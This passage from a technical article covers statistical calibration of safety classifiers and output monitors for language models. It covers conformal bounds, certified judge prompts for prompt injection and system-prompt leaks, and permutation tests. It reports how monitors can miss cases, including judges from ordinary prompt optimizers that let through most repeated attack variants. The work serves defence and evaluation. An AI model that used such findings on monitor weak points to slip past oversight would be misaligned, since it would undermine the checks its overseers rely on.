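Now a new positive arrives. If it is exchangeable with the calibration positives, each of the $n+1$ cases is equally likely to have the lowest score. The classifier misses the new case only if it scores below all the others, so the expected miss rate is at most

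$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among n independent positives, the probability that the classifier misses a new positive from the same distribution is at most 1/(n + 1). This limit is 7.7% for 12 positives and 20% for four. To apply the rule to four independent incidents, the developer uses the lowest-scoring output from each one. The 20% limit then applies to the probability that the classifier misses at least one output of a new incident, provided that new incidents produce about as many outputs as the old ones.

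This guarantee holds for any classifier, even one that scores cases at random. With random scores, the lowest of 12 positives would on average score above only 1/13 of harmless cases, so an operator who set the threshold at that score would get the guaranteed miss rate by flagging about 92% of harmless traffic.

This method needs calibration positives that the classifier was not trained on, so the developer in the invented example cannot use it after training on all 12 outputs. The method suits cases like that of Aziz and colleagues, who already had a harmfulness direction and needed only a threshold for a new language.

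The 7.7% is an average over all the sets of 12 positives that the developer might have collected, and the miss rate for any one set may be higher. If the positives are independent and the scores have no ties, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds $q$ is $(1-q)^{12}$. About 38% of sets give a miss rate above 7.7%, and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 22.1%. With four positives, 41% of sets give a miss rate above 20%, and the 95% bound is 52.7%. These are the earlier bounds expressed as miss rates (22.1% is 100% minus 77.9%).

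### How many harmless cases a false-alarm limit needs

The same reasoning works for false alarms. Let the developer collect $m$ independent negatives, set the threshold at the highest of their scores, and flag only cases that score above it. For the true false-alarm rate to exceed $\alpha$, all $m$ negatives must have missed the top-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of harmless cases, which happens with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this below a small failure probability $\delta$, the developer needs

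$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies this formula in an audit of monitors for AI agents and sets no threshold when there are too few negatives. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), a limit of 5% requires 59 independent negatives and a limit of 1% requires 299, so the 300 held-out conversations in the invented example are just enough for 1%. A limit of 0.1%, the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues chose for their system, would require 2,995.

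The developer has to count conversations here, using the highest score in each, because the five outputs of a conversation are not independent. Treating the 1,500 held-out outputs as independent would give a limit of 0.2%, which the data don't justify. Counting conversations also makes sense if each false alarm interrupts a whole conversation. A classifier with a 5% false-alarm rate per output would interrupt 22.6% of harmless five-output conversations if the outputs were independent.

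With more negatives than the minimum, the developer can lower the threshold. If the limit on the false alarm rate is 5%, 300 conversations allow a threshold at the ninth-highest score, which leaves eight false alarms in the calibration set. That is a rate of 2.7%, and the observed rate has to be this far below 5% to give 95% confidence that the true rate is within the limit.

The formula guarantees only that the developer can set a threshold, but the classifier may detect very little at that threshold. In the invented example, if one harmless conversation scores above all 12 positives, the threshold for a 1% limit on false alarms would miss all of them. The developer could then satisfy a limit on misses or a limit on false alarms, but not necessarily both.

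### Conformal risk control and Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced conformal risk control in 2022 as a generalisation of the rule with the lowest-scoring positive. It allows some misses in the calibration set, and it works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the classifier becomes more cautious. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that read a language model's output as the model produces it. To keep the expected miss rate at or below $\epsilon$, the developer picks the highest threshold at which

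$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $k$ is the number of calibration positives that the classifier misses at that threshold. With $k = 0$ this is the earlier rule. With 12 positives and one miss, the limit rises to 15.4%.

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the future positive. If the developer could already see that case and chose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases was at most $\epsilon$, the expected loss on the future case would also be at most $\epsilon$, because the cases are exchangeable. The developer can't see it, so the formula assumes that the classifier will miss it. This assumption can lower the threshold but never raise it, and a lower threshold can't increase the miss rate.

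Schirmer and colleagues contrast this guarantee, which holds on average, with one that holds at a stated confidence. To get the second guarantee, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each threshold and picks the highest threshold whose bound is still within the limit. This takes about three times as many positives as the average guarantee, or more when the limit is loose. The table gives the smallest number of independent positives each guarantee needs, assuming the classifier misses none of them.

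| Limit on the miss rate | Guarantee on average | Guarantee at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

A guarantee on average suits a company that calibrates hundreds of classifiers and cares about their overall miss rate. A guarantee that holds with a stated confidence is more relevant to a developer who calibrates one classifier, once, for a serious harm. It also needs a stronger assumption, since Gao points out that exchangeability without independence is not enough. If all the calibration conversations come from a single day, they may be exchangeable with another conversation from that day, in which case the guarantee on average holds for that conversation. But they can't support a claim at 95% confidence about the miss rate over all days, because one quiet day could make the classifier look much better than it is.

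Learn-then-Test, another method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, lets the developer choose among any candidates, such as different probes, prompts, or combinations of settings, instead of only varying a single threshold. For each candidate, the developer tests the hypothesis that its miss rate exceeds the limit. A candidate passes if its results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis. The developer can then pick the passing candidate with the fewest false alarms.

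The test has to be stricter when there are more candidates, because a bad one is more likely to pass by luck. Suppose a developer tries 13 probes on four incidents, and each probe has only a 50% chance of flagging any given incident. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one probe flags all four is 57%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted failure probability by the number of candidates. With $0.05/13$ in place of 0.05, a perfect score on 12 independent outputs gives a lower bound of 62.9%, and a perfect score on four incidents gives 24.9%.

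### Certified prompts and monitors

Jawad and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to select prompts for judge models, prompted classifiers that answer only whether to block or allow a case. These models have no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to look for a better prompt. In their simpler method, CPS, an automatic optimizer writes 20 candidate prompts using only training data. The researchers then test all 20 on separate cases, with an overall confidence of 90%, and keep the passing prompt that allows the most harmless cases.

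With 20 candidates, a prompt needs at least 15 positives, with none missed, to pass at a miss-rate limit of 30%. It needs 24 at a limit of 20% and 51 at a limit of 10%. The 12 positives in the invented example are too few for any of these limits. Jawad and colleagues had between 140 and 903 positives for certification, covering prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text or typed by a user to hijack the model), leaks of a confidential system prompt, and disclosure of sensitive information.

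Their second method, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to the certification results. This would normally invalidate the guarantee, since a prompt could gradually become fitted to the cases used to certify it. CRISP therefore limits how much information about those cases reaches the search. It first computes a bound from the training data and checks the certification data only if that bound is good enough. If the certification data confirm the result, the search receives only that confirmation. If they don't, it receives a rounded error rate, and each disagreement uses up part of a limited budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

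The table compares the limits with the miss rates on separate test data. The judge was GPT-4o mini for the two prompt injection datasets, BIPIA and Deepset, and GPT-5.4 mini for the other two tasks.

| Task | Positives for certification | Limit | Miss rate, CPS | Miss rate, CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 903 | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| BIPIA | 903 | 20% | 12% | 11% |
| BIPIA | 903 | 30% | 25% | 20% |
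| Deepset | 149 | 10% | no prompt passed | 2% |
| Deepset | 149 | 20% | 5% | 13% |
| Deepset | 149 | 30% | 16% | 11% |
| System prompt leaks | 140 | 30% | 21% | 8% |
| Sensitive information | 889 | 30% | 15% | 22% |

All the miss rates are within the limits, mostly by a wide margin, partly because the samples are small. To pass at 10% with 149 positives and 20 candidates, a prompt may miss at most five of the positives, or 3.4%. With 903 positives, it may miss about 7%. The stricter requirement for small samples helps explain why no CPS prompt passed at the strictest limit on Deepset. The Deepset test set contained only 55 attacks, so the miss rates in those rows are rough.

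Jawad and colleagues repeated the CRISP experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA, because a single split can't show whether a method's guarantee holds 90% of the time. Each split had about 360 positives for certification. With the miss rate limited to 20%, CRISP found a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 stayed within the limit on test data, with an average miss rate of 9%. With a 30% limit, it found a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 stayed within the limit, with an average of 15%. The method seems conservative, at least when calibration and test cases come from the same pool.

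Strict limits can reduce the share of harmless cases allowed. On BIPIA, the CRISP prompt for GPT-4o mini allowed 86% of harmless cases at a limit of 30%, but only 58% at a limit of 10%. The CPS prompt allowed 84% at the 10% limit, so part of the drop with CRISP came from the search rather than the limit itself.

Schirmer and colleagues mostly controlled false alarms. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They calibrate the threshold on complete outputs, so the limit on false alarms applies to a whole output, however many times the monitor checks it. They tried limits from 5% upwards on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to elicit harmful replies. Both the conformal thresholds and those with stated confidence kept false alarms within the limits. The paper does not give the sizes of the calibration sets, so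 readers can't tell from it how few cases would have been enough.

Recall depended on the score. On one harmfulness dataset, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs when it used a scoring model already fine-tuned on that dataset's training examples. On a collection of red-teaming conversations, with the general guard model Llama Guard, recall stayed below 80%. For mathematical errors at a false-alarm limit of about 30%, recall was above 90% with a specialised scoring model and about 50% with the language model's own token probabilities. The false-alarm guarantee held for both of these scores.

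The researchers also set a limit on missed errors, but only for the mathematical task. The monitors stayed within this limit, but false alarms became frequent when it was strict. False alarms were more frequent for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a Mistral model that solved 26%.

### Which risk the certificate limits

A certificate's usefulness depends on how it defines risk. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a system that checks a language model's output claim by claim and regenerates any claim that a guard model rates as unsafe. The bound is the smaller of two standard upper limits on the average risk. If the calibration set contains no risk at all, it reduces to the exact binomial bound, $1 - \delta^{1/n}$, so the more elaborate mathematics does not make up for the shortage of cases.

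The researchers set a risk limit of 10% and tested their system on two collections of harmful requests, to which they added text optimised to break the model's safeguards. The measured risk stayed below 10% in every configuration. They don't report the calibration size or the confidence level. More importantly, the risk in this experiment is the probability of harm that a guard model assigns to an output. If the guard model misses a type of harmful claim, the system won't regenerate it and the measurement won't count it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the quality of the guard model. A developer with a few confirmed positives could avoid this dependence by certifying against human labels, but would again have only 12 cases to work with.

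Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies certificates for a different quantity, the average error among the outputs that a system releases. The system may withhold outputs it is unsure about. Let $\mu$ be the error rate over all outputs, $\alpha$ the limit for released ones, and $r$ the share that the system releases. Even if every withheld output is wrong, the errors must add up, so $\mu \le \alpha r + (1 - r)$. Rearranged, this gives a minimum for the share withheld:

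$$1 - r \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

If a model is wrong 24% of the time, keeping the error rate among released outputs to at most 10% requires withholding at least 15.6% of outputs. More calibration data or a better score can't reduce this minimum.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and limit, with limits from 5% to 20%, at 90% confidence. The datasets had 400 to 3,610 examples, and Kotte used 60% of them for calibration. The best of three bounds certified only 80 combinations (11.2%), and the simplest certified 51. None of these certificates failed on test data, and over five random splits only one of the best bound's 409 certificates failed. With 10% of the data used for calibration, the best bound certified just 4.2% of combinations. The tasks that models often got wrong most needed a guarantee, but they were the hardest to certify.

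When a harm is rare, a low rate of harmful outputs among those released doesn't show that a classifier works. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, then fewer than 1% of released outputs are harmful even without a classifier, and a developer could certify this by checking 299 random outputs and finding none harmful. To show that a classifier detects a rare harm, the developer has to certify the miss rate instead, which is the share of harmful outputs the classifier fails to flag.

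Kotte's comparison also shows that the choice of bound matters in small samples. If a classifier catches all of 12 independent positives, the simplest bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, puts the miss rate at up to 35.3%, while the exact binomial bound puts it at up to 22.1%. A bound that uses the measured variance can be tighter than Hoeffding's in large samples, but at 90% confidence it is always looser with fewer than 35 cases. For a plain count of hits and misses, the exact bound is the better choice for a developer with a dozen positives.

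### When future cases differ from the calibration cases

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability. Without it, a new positive is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the limit of $1/(n+1)$ is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the developer calibrates on 12 independent positives, and 30% of future attacks then use a new technique that always scores below the threshold. The expected miss rate can rise from 7.7% to about 35%.

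Kotte measured the effect of a shift in data by calibrating on one dataset and applying the threshold to another, for example between two collections of texts for recognising names. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. However, the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new cases, so the system could have met the limit only by withholding a large share of its outputs. The failures therefore reflect the difficulty of the new datasets as well as the shift. Gao's audit found a similar problem with false alarms. Thresholds meant to allow a false alarm rate of 10% produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on test data.

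One response is to keep adjusting the threshold as labels arrive. In Kotte's experiments with gradual drift, this reduced violations from 15 out of 25 to one. It did not help with jumps between datasets, where the adjusted thresholds also failed in 14 of 16 transfers. A stricter monitor, which withheld any output it could not certify, had no violations, but it needed the correct answer for every case, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary shift if it receives the correct answers only for the outputs it releases. Operators of safety classifiers usually lack labels for the unflagged outputs instead, because reviewers mostly look at flagged cases.

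Another difficulty is that attackers can try again. Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 variants of each attack and counted the attack as successful if the judge allowed any of them. Prompts from two ordinary optimizers eventually let through 80% of attacks, while the CRISP prompt with a 10% limit let through at most 7%. This is encouraging, but the certificate does not cover repeated attempts, and the experiment used only 30 attacks. Even if those were a random sample of such attacks, two failures in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The certificate also becomes invalid if the judge model or the mix of attacks or users changes.

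For a developer with few positives, the most serious violation of exchangeability may already be in the calibration set. Every confirmed harmful output was noticed somehow, perhaps because a user complained or an older classifier flagged it. Harmful outputs that went unnoticed may be subtler and score lower. If so, the 12 known positives are not exchangeable with the harmful outputs the classifier most needs to find, and collecting more positives in the same way would tighten the bound without correcting the bias.

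## Label-permutation tests

A developer who has already trained on all 12 positives can still run a label-permutation test because, unlike the guarantees in the previous section, it doesn't require positives kept out of training. However, it can support only a weaker claim, that the features are linked to the labels beyond what chance would produce.

### The procedure

The developer first runs the whole training procedure on the real labels and records a score, such as the cross-validated AUROC. The test then has three steps:

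1. Shuffle the labels among the cases, keeping the number of positives the same.
2. Run the whole procedure again on the shuffled labels, including any selection of features, layer or threshold.
3. Record the new score, and repeat until there are $k$ of them.

If $b$ of the $k$ shuffles score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b + 1}{k + 1}.$$

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real labelling. If the features carry no information about the labels, the real labelling is like any random shuffle, and its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $k+1$ scores. A p-value of 0.05 or less then occurs at most 5% of the time. Without the added 1s, a developer could report a p-value of zero, which no finite number of random shuffles can justify.

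Comparing the real score with shuffles is also safer than comparing it with an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the developer has four incidents and four harmless conversations and leaves out one at a time. When an incident is left out, the classifier trains on three incidents and four harmless conversations, so it leans slightly towards "harmless". When a harmless conversation is left out, it leans slightly towards "harmful". With no real signal, the AUROC therefore tends to fall below 0.5. The shuffled runs have the same bias, so it does not distort the p-value.

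The score has to come from held-out cases. A linear probe with 2,560 weights fits its 512 training outputs perfectly under almost any labelling, so scoring it on those outputs would give a p-value of 1.

Repeating the selection steps matters most when there are many features and few sources. With four incidents and four harmless conversations, as before, averaging each activation entry over a conversation's outputs leaves eight numbers per entry. A meaningless entry separates the two groups perfectly with probability 2/70, because four conversations can be chosen from eight in 70 ways, and in two of these the chosen four have the highest or lowest values. Among 2,560 meaningless entries, about 73 would separate the groups perfectly. A developer who picks one of these before shuffling the labels gets a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, from noise. If the developer picks the best entry again after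 each shuffle, nearly every shuffle also produces a perfect one, and the p-value is close to 1.

A thousand shuffles are usually enough. At a true p-value of 0.05, the standard error of the estimate is 0.007 with 1,000 shuffles and 0.022 with 100. Running 1,000 shuffles takes little compute for a probe, because the activations do not depend on the labels and the developer computes them only once. It takes far more for a guard model with billions of parameters, which the developer has to fine-tune again for each shuffle.

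### Shuffling only the test labels

Shuffling only the labels of the test cases avoids retraining, but it tests whether one particular classifier does better than chance, whereas shuffling all the labels and retraining each time tests whether the training procedure can learn any classifier that does. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) compares the two versions.

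They prefer retraining, though they call the difference subtle, have no formal analysis of it, and expect it to be negligible in large samples. In small samples, it can be large. If the developer trains on two incidents and two harmless conversations and tests on the other four, the test conversations can be labeled in only six ways, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, whereas retraining uses all eight conversations.

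Shuffling test labels also does not account for a choice that the developer made by looking at the test cases, such as picking the layer with the best test result. The p-value is then too low, as in the example with the 2,560 entries. But the version without retraining is more relevant for an operator who wants to know about the classifier that will run and who has enough untouched positives.

### Weak links and low p-values

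Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, studied two tests. One, the label test described above, had long been common in computational biology. They found that this test gives low p-values even when the class structure in the data is weak.

A large dataset can make a very weak link significant, because a p-value depends on both the strength of the link and the amount of data. Suppose a classifier is right on 54% of 2,000 independent held-out cases, half of them positive. Chance would give 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so the result is more than three and a half standard deviations above chance. The p-value is about 0.0002, even though the classifier is nearly useless.

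Ramdas and colleagues give a more general reason. For two classes with normally distributed features, they show that the number of examples needed to detect a difference grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, while the number needed for prediction typically grows with $d$. For $d = 2{,}560$, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 51. A developer can therefore have enough data to show that the features and labels are linked long before having enough to train a good classifier.

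Their analysis also explains why a high p-value is poor evidence against a link. When the difference between the classes is small, a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy on half of the data needs about $\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.5$ times as many examples as the best possible test. They conjecture that leave-one-out accuracy would avoid this loss, and warn that the loss matters most when data are scarce.

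Ojala and Garriga's other test shuffles features instead of labels. Within each class, it shuffles each feature's values separately among the cases, which preserves the feature's distribution in that class but breaks up the combinations of features. A low p-value then means the classifier uses the way features occur together.

Suppose every harmful output names a poison and gives a dose, while half the harmless outputs only name a poison and the other half only give a dose. A classifier that combines the two features separates the classes perfectly. Shuffling within classes leaves the harmful outputs unchanged, but about a quarter of the harmless ones now have both features and look like harmful ones. The classifier does worse on the shuffled data, so the p-value is low.

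A high p-value in this test suggests that a simpler classifier, which treats each feature separately, might do as well. This isn't a defect, because simplicity is usually an advantage with only 12 positives. But the test is hard to interpret when the outputs come from a few incidents, because shuffling features among all 12 outputs also makes outputs from the same incident less alike.

### y-randomization in chemistry

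Chemists have long used the label-permutation test, which they call y-randomization. Their quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models predict a measured effect $y$, such as toxicity, from features called descriptors, which are numbers that describe a molecule. To run the test, chemists shuffle $y$ among the molecules and rebuild the model.

QSAR models often use a handful of descriptors from a pool of hundreds, so selection is a serious problem. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) therefore requires each shuffled run to start from the original pool and repeat the original model-building procedure. The paper also tests a variant that replaces the descriptors with random numbers. On average, the best models built from random numbers fit the data better than the best models built from real descriptors with a shuffled $y$. Real descriptors correlate with each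 other, so they offer fewer independent chances of a lucky match than an equally large pool of random numbers.

The paper recommends comparing a model with both benchmarks where possible. The researchers applied this test to several recently published QSAR equations, and some failed. Outsiders can run the random-number version even when the developers have not published their full pool of descriptors. Activation entries correlate with each other too, so the random-number benchmark would probably also be the stricter one for a probe.

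Leave-one-out validation can miss a chance correlation, as a published model of 15 compounds shows. The model uses three descriptors to predict how strongly the compounds inhibit a mouse enzyme involved in inflammation. Chemists measure such a model by $Q^2$, which is 1 if it predicts every left-out compound perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. They usually require at least 0.5. This model had a $Q^2$ of 0.80, and a version built without two of the compounds predicted both to within 5%. But when chemists shuffled the activities among the compounds and rebuilt the model, the scores varied widely, and the chemists expected that slightly more shuffles would produce models very close to the real one. They concluded that the model rested on chance correlation.

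That verdict depends on a strict criterion, which treated a shuffled model as indistinguishable from the real one unless the two were nearly four standard deviations apart. More than 40% of the shuffled models fell within that distance. The real model appeared acceptable by another common criterion, based on regression lines through the shuffled results. The p-value avoids such choices but requires more shuffles than the 10 to 25 that the same chemists considered sufficient. Its minimum is 1/11 (0.091) with 10 shuffles and 1/26 (0.038) with 25.

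The same chemists also rebuilt a model that had passed every check with 50 compounds, using only 15 of them. The smaller model still had a $Q^2$ of 0.78 and predicted two held-out compounds to within 7%, but it failed y-randomization. The relationship had held up well among the 50 compounds, so the smaller model probably failed because 15 compounds were too few to tell the relationship from chance. A developer whose classifier fails the test with a dozen positives should likewise conclude that a dozen may be too few to tell a real relationship from chance.

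### Shuffling whole sources

When several outputs come from one source, shuffling their labels separately can make a worthless classifier look significant. Suppose the developer has four incidents and four harmless conversations, each with three outputs, and the activations differ only by which conversation an output belongs to. The developer leaves out one output at a time and scores it by the average label of the two outputs most similar to it. These are always the other two from the same conversation, which share its label, so the AUROC is 1.

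If the developer shuffles the labels of the 24 outputs individually, there are 2,704,156 ways to choose which 12 are harmful. Only 70 of these give all the outputs in each conversation the same label, and only these 70 produce an AUROC of 1. The p-value is therefore 70/2,704,156, or about 0.00003, although the classifier has learned nothing about harm. If the developer shuffles the labels of whole conversations instead, outputs from the same conversation always share a label, so all 70 possible labellings produce an AUROC of 1 and the p-value is 1.

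Holding out whole conversations corrects the AUROC in this example, but shuffling each output's label separately would still make the p-value too low. Outputs from the same conversation tend to get similar scores, so one or two conversations can produce a high AUROC by chance. Separate shuffling breaks up the labels within each conversation, which makes a high AUROC look rarer than it is.

Statisticians have found the same problem in other settings. In *Discriminative calibration* (2023), which uses classifiers to check Bayesian computations, shuffling labels across batches of related examples gave p-values with the wrong distribution when the null hypothesis was true. In the simulations of *Permutation tests under a rotating sampling plan with clustered data* (2020), standard tests that ignored clusters rejected true null hypotheses too often. A permutation test that accounted for the clusters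 had a rejection rate much closer to the intended 5%.

The most detailed study of source-level shuffling comes from biomedicine. In *Beyond Perfect Scores*, Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) observe that many datasets contain thousands of cells or spectra from only a few dozen patients, animals or bacterial strains. They shuffle the labels between sources, so that all the data from one source share a label, and train a new model for each shuffle.

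They first tried the test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a signal they controlled. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and rotated the images of one class by a chosen angle. Each digit is a source, and there are 252 ways to divide ten digits into two labelled groups of five. Without rotation, the digits in a class have nothing in common except their label, yet a small image-recognition network reached an accuracy of 98.5%. It had learned to recognise the ten digits, which works equally well for any other grouping, so the p-value was above 0.9. With a rotation of 45 degrees, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point, but the p-value dropped to 0.008.

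The table shows selected results. The clothing images come from a similar collection in which the researchers tinted one class red. For the bacteria, each source is a separate strain or isolate.

| Task | Possible labellings | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 45° rotation | 252 | 99.9% | 0.008 |
| Clothing, no tint | 252 | 93.7% | 0.412 |
| Clothing, strongest tint | 252 | 100.0% | 0.004 |
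| Bacteria, antibiotic resistance | 252 | 72.0% | 0.312 |
| Bacteria, Gram type | 120 | 76.1% | 0.340 |
| Bacteria, two species | 126 | 77.0% | 0.048 |
| Bacteria, penicillin or meropenem group | 6,435 | 80.1% | 0.015 |
| Bacteria, methicillin resistance | 10 | 70.4% | 0.900 |

Accuracy predicted the p-value poorly. Models for resistance, Gram type and species had accuracies within about five percentage points of one another, but only the species model had a p-value below 0.05, and only slightly.

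The p-value also depended on the model. For the two antibiotic groups, a simple neural network had an accuracy of 75.0% and a p-value of 0.105, while an improved one had an accuracy of 77.8% and a p-value of 0.001. A high p-value may therefore mean that the model was too weak to find a real link between the inputs and the labels.

Random variation in training can matter even more. On digits rotated by 30 degrees, a small transformer had a p-value of 0.004 in one experiment, but over five repetitions the average was 0.644 with a standard deviation of 0.368. Wadduwage and colleagues attribute such irregular results to using too powerful a model for the task. With a much smaller transformer, p-values declined fairly steadily as the rotation increased, but they chose that model after seeing the irregular results, so their explanation needs independent confirmation. A developer who fine-tunes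 a large guard model should repeat the test with several random seeds. A linear probe that always converges to the same solution does not have this problem.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) applies shuffling by group to classifiers trained on the internal states of language models. The classifiers use four labels to describe how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. In each of 1,000 permutations, the researchers randomly exchanged the four labels separately for each group of related scenarios, applied the same exchange to every example in the group, and retrained the classifier. In a version that left out one family of scenarios at a time, they also repeated the choice of regularization, a setting that limits how closely the classifier fits its training data.

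Unlike the tests described so far, this one shuffled only the training labels and kept the real labels on a separate benchmark. It therefore tests whether the training labels help the classifier with real cases. A developer with 12 positives would have to set some aside for the benchmark, leaving even fewer to shuffle.

### The smallest attainable p-value

Shuffling whole sources reduces the number of possible labellings, which limits how low the p-value can go. Four incidents and four harmless conversations give 70 labellings. At least two of these match the real score, the true labelling and the one that swaps "harmful" and "harmless" throughout. A linear probe retrained on the swapped labels has the same weights with their signs reversed, so it separates the two groups exactly as well. The swap also leaves the nearest-neighbour vote's score unchanged. The smallest attainable p-value is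 therefore 2/70, or 0.029.

| Harmful sources | Harmless sources | Labellings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.100 |
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 1/35 = 0.029 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 4 | 5 | 126 | 1/126 = 0.008 |

With three incidents and three harmless conversations, even a perfect classifier cannot reach a p-value of 0.05. Adding one harmless conversation solves this, because no permutation can swap all the labels when the groups differ in size.

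The symmetry between the real labels and a full swap can fail. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate treats the two classes differently, so the swap may score higher or lower than the real labels. A fine-tuned guard model can already partly distinguish harmful outputs because of its earlier training, so the swapped labels may be harder for it to learn.

Wadduwage and colleagues give the smallest possible p-value as one divided by the number of labellings, or 0.004 for 252 labellings. But nine of the 18 p-values for their image-recognition network on digits and clothing are 0.008, which matches 2/252, probably because the labelling that swaps the two classes scored at least as well as the real one. In three other cases the p-value was 0.004, so the swapped labelling must have scored slightly lower.

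Their result on methicillin resistance shows why a developer should calculate this minimum before running the test. The data came from two resistant and three susceptible isolates, which allow only ten labellings. The minimum p-value was therefore 0.1, and no model could have produced a significant result. The researchers nevertheless interpreted the three models' p-values, all at least 0.8, as agreement that the spectra contain no sign of resistance. The high p-values do show that the reported accuracies of 70% to 80% are no evidence of a link between the spectra and resistance.

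In the invented example, the developer also has 100 harmless conversations for training. There are 4,598,126 ways to choose four conversations out of 104, so the number of labellings no longer limits the p-value. The harmless conversations have five outputs each and the incidents have three, so the shuffled runs would often have more positive outputs to train on than the real run. To prevent this, the developer should take the same number of outputs from every conversation, say three.

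The additional conversations allow the test to reach lower p-values, but the developer still has only four incidents. A lower p-value from more negatives is stronger evidence that these four differ from ordinary traffic in some way, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that the difference is harm.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who probe language models use a related method for a different purpose. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the language model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the distinction on its own from enough examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to distinguish these two explanations.

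*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the recipe in two steps. The researcher assigns a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary, and then labels the whole corpus accordingly. If "walk" happens to get the label "adjective", it is an adjective wherever it occurs. A probe can learn this only by memorising words. The researcher then computes

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

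Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes had higher selectivity than small neural networks that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy. They also found that one layer of the language model ELMo gave about the same accuracy as a set of random representations, but much higher selectivity.

A permutation test ranks the real score among many scores obtained with random labels to get a p-value. A control task instead subtracts the random-label score from the real one to measure how much of the probe's success might be memorisation, and this difference has no error rate attached. The labelling in a control task is close to shuffling by source, because each word keeps its random label throughout the corpus, just as each conversation keeps its shuffled label for all its outputs.

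*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions how to interpret selectivity, pointing out that a lookup table can solve a control task without any learned parameters. The table returns each word's label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. If 10% of the words in the test set are new and the most common label is wrong for 80% of those, the table is right 92% of the time.

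Hewitt and Liang also assumed that success on random labels depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by replacing the trained language model with one with random weights. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially for all three kinds of probe, so this accuracy also depends on the model's representations. Probes on different language models may therefore differ in selectivity for reasons unrelated to the probes.

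The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents the method as a baseline for probes and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. For safety classifiers, high selectivity is not enough to show this. If all the harmful examples share a writing style, a probe that detects only the style will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high.

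### What a low p-value supports

If the test retrains the classifier after each shuffle and shuffles labels by source, a low p-value is evidence that the features and labels are related. This is useful when 12 outputs come from four incidents and the developer has tried many layers and probes. The test can also reveal a faulty procedure. If shuffled labels regularly give an AUROC well above 0.5, the developer has probably selected features on the test cases or split a source between training and test data.

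Wadduwage and colleagues describe a low p-value as evidence of a true, generalisable relationship, and even of a causal one. Their reasoning treats the labels as if they had been randomly assigned to the sources, but resistance in bacteria is not randomly assigned. If a laboratory had measured all the resistant strains on the same day, a model could get a low p-value by detecting the day of measurement rather than resistance.

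Confirmed harmful outputs have a similar problem, because they reach the developer by other routes than the harmless examples. The two groups will almost certainly differ in length, topic or style, so there is a link to find even if the classifier detects nothing about harm. (Researchers have evidence that some probes do learn style, which the next section covers.)

A low p-value also does not show that recall is high. With enough sources, the earlier classifier with an AUROC of 0.98 and no recall at a 1% false-alarm rate would easily pass the test. The developer needs held-out positives and the bounds described earlier to put an upper limit on the miss rate. The test cannot show that the link will hold for a fifth incident of a new kind, because every shuffle rearranges the labels of the same few sources.

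A developer can make a low p-value more informative by pairing each incident with a harmless conversation of similar topic, length and style, and shuffling labels only within the pairs. Something that differs within the pairs, such as harm, then has to explain the result. However, shuffling within pairs allows fewer labellings. Four pairs allow only $2^4 = 16$, and swapping the labels in every pair scores as well as the true labelling, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. The developer would need six incidents, each with a good match, to get below 0.05.

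## Tests on new sources and altered wording

To find out whether a classifier works on new incidents, the developer has to train it on some sources and test it on one left out of training. Two other checks help explain the result. Running a word-counting classifier on the same data shows how well vocabulary alone separates harmful outputs from harmless ones. Rewriting the test cases to change their meaning but keep their form, or the reverse, shows which of the two the classifier responds to.

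### Probes that fail on unfamiliar collections

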